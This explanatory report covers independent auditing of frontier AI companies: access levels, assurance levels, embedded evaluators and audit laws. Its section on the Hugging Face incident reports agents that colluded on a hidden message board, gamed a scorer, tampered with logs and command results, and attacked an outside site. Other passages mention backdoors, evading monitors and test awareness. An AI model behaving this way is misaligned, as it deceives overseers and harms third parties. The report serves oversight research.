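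| Did someone switch off a safeguard? | History of settings, with approver, time and outcome | The engineers who run the safeguard | Test requests that the safeguard should block; users' incident reports; staff |
| Did the company leave out bad test results? | List of all test runs, including repeated and abandoned ones | The safety team | The auditor's own rerun of a sample |
| Did managers overrule safety objections? | Minutes that include dissenting views | The committee or executive that decided | The people who objected |

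Suppose Fennimore started using a model internally on 10 May and says it finished testing the model for cyberattack skills on 8 May. The auditor first compares the model's hash in the test report with the hash in the internal inference log. If they differ, Fennimore tested a different version from the one it used. The auditor then looks for the test in the job log. If the report describes 2,000 attempts at hacking tasks but the log contains no such job before 10 May, one of the two records is wrong.

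These comparisons catch carelessness well, because different teams produce the records and a mistake would go unnoticed only if both teams made matching ones. They are weaker against fraud, since managers could order both teams to falsify their records. To check for an undeclared training run, the auditor can ask the cloud provider or the power company. But hardly anyone outside Fennimore would know which model its engineers used in May, so the best independent evidence would come from the engineers.

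Auditors therefore need to interview staff as well as read documents. The auditor should choose whom to interview, or the company could offer only people who will support its account. Staff also need to know that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from answering and that the company can't punish them for answering. Anonymity may not protect them if, for example, only three people could have switched off a safeguard. Routine interviews with many employees would help, because meeting the auditor would then not identify anyone as a source. Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels for whistleblowers and, in the most demanding audits, rewards for reporting compute that the company has not accounted for.

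A company can also refuse to hand over a record. Brundage and colleagues propose that, as in financial auditing, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion from any refusal made without good reason. An independent mediator would settle disputes quickly so that a company could not delay the audit by arguing about its scope.

### Degrees of access to a model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

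| Access | What the auditor gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Finding failures that the auditor thinks to test for |
| Grey-box | Also gets some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | More precise tests and stronger attacks |
| White-box | Can read the weights and internal signals, and can fine-tune the model | Finding hidden abilities and the causes of failures |
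| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Tracing problems to the developer's decisions |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are insufficient because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A model with a backdoor that responds to one odd phrase could pass thousands of ordinary tests. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a product refuses a harmful request, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter.

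White-box access gives the auditor several ways around these limits. Gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, make it easier to find inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden; other researchers have almost entirely undone such training with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can also examine the model's internal signals. For example, queries can turn up cases where a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics, but they can't rule this out. Finding that the model's internal signals don't distinguish conservative from liberal users would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

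*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument by Casper and colleagues, since a minimum need not be sufficient. But the paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, a concern that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research raised about the low deception rates it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

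Even with unlimited access to the weights, an auditor could answer few of the questions in the evidence table. The weights don't show when the company tested the model, who approved its use or whether a second cluster exists. The auditor needs outside-the-box access to find out any of this.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels that combine model access and information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The black-, grey- and white-box labels do not always mean the same thing. Charnock and colleagues, for example, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An audit report should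 therefore list what the auditor could actually do.

It should also include how much time the auditor had. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Over a longer period, however, the developer may change the model so much before release that the results no longer apply.

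### Four levels of assurance

A correct audit finding can still mislead if it covers the wrong thing. An auditor might find that a company's main chatbot is safe, but the company's engineers may be using a less restricted model, or someone may change the chatbot's filters a week later. Stolen weights could also make the safeguards on a public product irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit has ruled them out. An AAL describes how much confidence the whole audit can give and is separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

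| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
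| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; compute allocation records; interviews across departments | Careless safety work; selective use of good test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undeclared runs, if compute accounting is good enough | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
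| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent audit teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections | Active deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks on queries and report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers of that report would learn little about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, checks that the model under audit is the one in use, and can confirm that the company followed its release procedure in a particular case.

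Compute allocation records first appear at AAL-2, but auditors cannot yet fully verify them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. An AAL-2 audit would therefore probably miss the cluster that Fennimore rents through a subsidiary. An AAL-3 auditor could demand the subsidiary's contracts and compare them with a full account of Fennimore's compute. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that Fennimore is trying to deceive them, so they would also test the monitoring equipment for tampering and inspect sites without warning.

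In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and pointed to early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so AAL-2 is the highest level that a company could plausibly aim for at present. They thought prompt investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic, since tamper-resistant chip counters alone could take years to develop and install.

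They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on compute, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Giving auditors access without leaking secrets

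Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, recommends giving outside assessors only the minimum information they need, and only after they show that they can protect it. A detailed description of a safeguard could help an attacker bypass it. Repeating a company's tests takes time and compute, and may require systems that the company can't share securely. The report also argues that outside assessments should complement internal safety work, since a company's own teams know its systems best.

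If a developer alone decides the minimum it must disclose, it can withhold a record that would contradict its claims. The Forum's report mainly describes tests of models in which the developer chooses when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and it does not cover broader auditing practices. It also acknowledges that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in operation. That is a strong reason to show auditors the logs and the live system too.

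*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) answers the security concern by matching protections to each kind of access. The report was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It rates how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft, manipulation and accidental exposure. Even queries carry some risk, because a competitor could train a copy of the model on its answers. Reading the weights carries a high risk of theft. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after an audit make every kind of access riskier.

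Developers would provide the technical protections, such as secure computing environments that prevent anyone from exporting the weights, isolated systems for fine-tuning, and accounts that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for most procedures, including vetting staff and reviewing logs of each session. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and tell the developer promptly about dangerous abilities they discover.

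This approach suits most of the questions in the evidence table, because few of them require the riskiest access. To find out whether Fennimore switched off a safeguard, an auditor needs to read the history of its settings and send test requests, but doesn't need the weights. An auditor looking for hidden abilities may need to fine-tune the model, but can do so on an isolated copy that no customer uses.

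Hurel and colleagues stress that their risk ratings are indicative and that some of the threats are hypothetical. They do describe one real leak. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights later appeared on a file-sharing network. That case supports keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but not refusing access altogether. The framework does not define how much access is sufficient, and its ratings do not cover staff interviews or records of management decisions. It can therefore help developers and auditors agree on how to share information safely, but not on what the developer must share.

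Casper and colleagues describe two ways for auditors to study a model's internals without taking a copy. Auditors could work in a secure room at the company, or run their tests remotely through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem, because the weights can be reconstructed from some outputs that look harmless. For disputed requests, Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object and someone else decides.

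They also point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But an auditor who works for several companies could also spread know-how. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "clean teams", a practice from company mergers that keeps people who see confidential information out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. A company could also show different parts of its systems to different auditors, although a lead auditor would still have to see enough to connect their findings.

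The secure environment must also protect the auditor's tests, or the developer could train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this two-way protection with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using the isolated areas on Nvidia H100 chips. The trials have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

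## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer independently) plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge) inside these companies. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control. Later in the year, METR examined OpenAI and Anthropic more closely.

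### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. They were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved.

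Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Three people could not read all of this closely in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse it. One of those models had taken part in the attack. In at least one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious, and the investigators had to correct it.

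Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately. On 8 July, one of them decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board on an internal OpenAI server. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool the scorer and hide the evidence. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. In their chain of thought, they most often said they joined to learn how the scorer worked.

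The most important finding for audits is that agents tampered with records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately made a command appear to return a false result, in easily recognisable tests of the technique. Agents also edited some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators saw no successful change to it. A developer therefore has to protect its records from its own AI agents as well as from its managers. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, according to its *Updates*.

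The investigation left several large questions open:

- *What happened before and after.* OpenAI set the period as 7 to 13 July. By its own account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.
- *How bad the breach was.* The agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes.
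- *Why the model behaved this way.* An internal model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity. OpenAI had withdrawn it from use, so the investigators could not run it again under different conditions.

In July, METR had called for investigations to establish both the "motives" behind such misbehaviour and how training had produced them, as The Decoder reported. The August investigation produced a lot of evidence about the motives, if agents' written reasoning reflects their real reasons, but very little about how training had produced them.

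### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR next investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on 5 November. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures for each area of work, measures of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

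Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering other evidence as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

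Some of the evidence came from models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but growth at the old pace would explain only the old rate of progress. A regulator who tracked only Anthropic's training compute could therefore have missed a doubling in the speed of progress. The finding does not rule out a contribution from compute used for experiments or for running AI agents. A full account of compute use, such as VCAD, would include both.

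The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

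METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. Readers can follow the argument from benchmark scores but have to take METR's word for much of the rest, and METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

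Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it does not rule out showing them to a second reviewer in confidence. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

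On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. After reading both the public report and a private version, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Nobody could have found this from the public version alone. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. Anthropic then gave METR deeper access, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and be invited back.

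### What the companies promised and what they delivered

In both investigations, METR answered particular questions and then left. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Amodei promised this for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged the same. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

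OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic and reported on it in March.

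In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October it also gave six people from METR employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The November reports come from other work, which McCandlish says began well before the pledge and is separate from it.

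OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo has the most detailed published plan, with a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
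2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Tests alone could provide little evidence about the third claim. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to tell from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Apollo's first stage therefore also includes training data, saved checkpoints, and the behaviours that OpenAI's monitoring systems have flagged. This covers some of what the Hugging Face investigation had to leave out.

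thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. On the published terms, that seems right. OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what the evaluation needs, whereas an employee can look around and notice things that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a looser voluntary commitment that several companies signed in late September, and does not mention Altman's pledge. By December, then, both companies had evaluators under agreement, but only Anthropic had granted what it called employee-level access. None of the embedded teams appears to have published its main findings yet.

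### The employees OpenAI dismissed

While OpenAI was still negotiating these agreements, it dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

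The two accounts could describe the same conduct, since an employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission may be both breaking a confidentiality rule and helping a safety assessment. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared and what the policy allowed, and neither side's public statements establish this. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators unless the company makes clear what they may say.

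Apollo's agreement bars the evaluator from publishing a claim on a staff member's word alone. Suppose the invented company Fennimore AI has agreed to the same terms, and an engineer tells the evaluator that someone switched off a safeguard for a week in May. Before publishing this, the evaluator must establish it independently, for example from the history of settings, or get Fennimore to confirm it formally. If Fennimore declines, the evaluator can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it also means that staff interviews mainly help an evaluator decide where to look. If an engineer is afraid to talk, the evaluator loses that lead.

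### Who decides what the public can read

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators had controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text.

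The terms of the work described here varied a lot, even for the same evaluator:

| Examination | What the company could keep out | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Non-public evidence it had not approved | That the companies approved the evidence but had no editorial control |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Everything except a broad summary, which OpenAI could also redact | Nothing about individual redactions |
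| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Information that OpenAI redacted | That nothing important to the conclusions was missing, except where noted |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and which conclusions this affected |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

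The right to disclose redactions is very valuable because it lets readers take missing evidence into account. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic know that important evidence is missing and can trust the conclusions less for that reason. The summary of OpenAI's monitoring system gives readers no way to tell whether OpenAI removed anything, although METR and Redwood expect more openness in future evaluations.

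The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds unreleased results from several competing companies is an obvious target, and a small nonprofit will struggle to match the security of the companies it examines.

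### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations. It does accept access and tokens (free use of models) from the companies, as METR's *Featured Research* states. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense in the Hugging Face investigation alone.

Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work, and Accenture has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, because its larger partnership gives it a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, however honest the people doing the work are.

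Credit-rating agencies are the standard warning about letting companies choose their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An agency that rated strictly could lose the customer to a more lenient rival. Evaluators chosen by AI companies have a similar incentive to be lenient. Refusing payment weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because a company can also decline to renew an evaluator's access, which would leave the evaluator with little to report.

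One proposed remedy is to license the verifiers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), suggest that governments require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set the results that these regulators have to achieve and could withdraw their licences. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom has promoted a related system of licensed verification organisations. The attraction is that governments lack technical staff, while private verifiers could compete to develop better methods. (Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has an interest in how such a system would work.)

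Licensing would stop a company from hiring an unqualified friend, but the company could still pick the most lenient licensed verifier. The credit rating agencies are a warning too, since American regulators had officially recognised the main ones for decades before the 2008 financial crisis. The government would have to check the verifiers' work as well as their credentials.

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, with the power to inspect audit firms and punish them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor who overlooks a problem now risks being caught by inspectors the company did not choose. A similar body for AI could redo a sample of each evaluator's work using the unredacted evidence. The public still could not see the evidence Anthropic redacted, but someone other than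 METR and Anthropic would have checked it. The body would need its own technical staff, who are scarce.

### A small number of evaluators

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The sum is large for a research nonprofit, but it would cover only about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute spending at its early 2026 rate. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, though that covers much more than evaluation.

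The shortage of people is probably more serious. METR could pay for dozens of moderate-assurance audits at the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate, but could not staff them. Three people spent at most 18 working days in total on site for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will do about two years of work in total. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His firm sells security services, so he has some interest in larger reviews, but six people reading internal documents, questioning staff and designing their own tests do have to leave most of the company unexamined.

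Some protections companies want would make the shortage worse. Reuters reports discussions about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but each company would then need its own team from a very small pool of specialists. It would also make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company's safeguards are much weaker than another's.

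## Audit duties in law and in voluntary agreements

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work there by invitation. Most laws on frontier AI still rely on developers to describe their own safety work. Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, but they don't start until 2028. The European Union has instead given its own officials the power to demand documents and examine models.

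### Four laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it applies to | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only with revenue above $500 million a year | Broadly the same developers as in California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; audits only with revenue above $500 million a year |
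| What developers must record | Technical documentation, including training compute; risk assessments; serious incidents | Safety framework, reports on released models, risk assessments, incidents | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents | Safety framework, reports on released models, risk assessments, incidents |
| Who checks, and with what access | The EU's AI Office or experts it appoints; documents, the model and its source code | No outside check required | No outside check required | An independent auditor every year, working to accepted auditing standards |
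| Who sees the result | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state receives risk summaries and incident reports | The public sees the framework; a state office receives incident reports | The public sees a summary and a redacted audit report; two state authorities receive the report |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Enforcement by the state attorney general |
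| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must already keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to fix a problem, or to restrict or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches its main duties.

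The Commission has held these powers for only four months, and nobody has to examine a developer until its officials decide to. The possible fines are much larger than in the American states. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. Both require safety disclosures and incident reports, and New York has created an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the developers write these summaries themselves. The law firm Cooley notes that neither state requires an independent audit of whether developers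 comply.

SB 315, the Illinois law, has similar disclosure duties and also requires an annual audit. The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act also requires developers to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, so the audit should cover those assessments too.

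Developers write their own safety frameworks, which limits what such an audit can find. Suppose Fennimore AI promises to test every model before "significant" internal use and defines that as use by more than 1,000 employees. An auditor could find that Fennimore had kept its promise even though 900 engineers had worked with an untested model. The auditor could recommend a stricter definition, but the finding of compliance would still be correct.

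The law firm Cooley warns companies that an audit report could guide regulators' investigations and be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is normal legal advice, but it could lead developers to put less in writing, and auditors need written records.

### Rules for auditors, a federal bill and a pledge

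Other instruments deal with audits but do not yet require any developer to be audited. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill, and the White House accord is a voluntary pledge.

| | SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it applies to | AI auditors in California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
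| What they must record | Audit reports and supporting documents, kept for ten years | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents, audit reports | Nothing specific |
| Who checks, and with what access | A registered auditor, if a company hires one | A yearly auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier; all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | An outside auditor that the company chooses; access left open |
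| Who sees the result | The state receives yearly reports on the methods and funding of top-tier auditors | The public sees redacted reports; the Commerce Department can see more | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | None |
| When it applies | Register due in 2027, compulsory from January 2029 | Not law | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

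### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. A law-firm summary on Mondaq describes them as the first American rules on who may audit AI.

AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may assess the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a job if a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's results and limitations.

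These rules could affect embedded evaluators. For instance, Faculty might struggle to meet the independence test because its parent company, Accenture, has a wider business partnership with Anthropic. But the rules apply only to audits of controls that state law requires. An audit of Anthropic's safety framework would probably be covered, while a study of how fast its models are improving might not be.

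SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. An audit under this law may help a company if someone later sues over harm from its model, because the audit is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. It is unclear how much weight a court would give it.

On 18 September, Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the upper tier. The Mondaq summary gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for opening the register. The order also told a state agency to work with national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four ideas:

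- placing verifiers permanently inside frontier AI companies;
- having them check the companies' safety frameworks, model reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- wider incident reporting that covers loss of control.

The first two recommendations would go well beyond the present laws, since California would send independent people to look for problems. But recommendations to a governor do not bind any company.

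### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each model it releases and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bigger developers would have further duties, depending on their revenue and spending over the previous three years:

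- *Large developers* have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework.
- *Very large developers* have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion. They would also need continuing assessment by a verifier with a federal licence.

A start-up that had spent $1 billion and earned $60 million over three years would therefore need an audit under the bill but not in Illinois. A laboratory with almost no revenue would not need one in either case, even if it had spent billions of dollars on models for its own use.

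Unlike a pure compliance auditor, the licensed verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is difficult to apply, and the bill gives no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Verifiers would propose their own methods when applying for a licence. They could lose the licence if a model they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

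The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could see the unredacted evidence, rule on excessive redactions and order another assessment to test the findings. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, and the verifier would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

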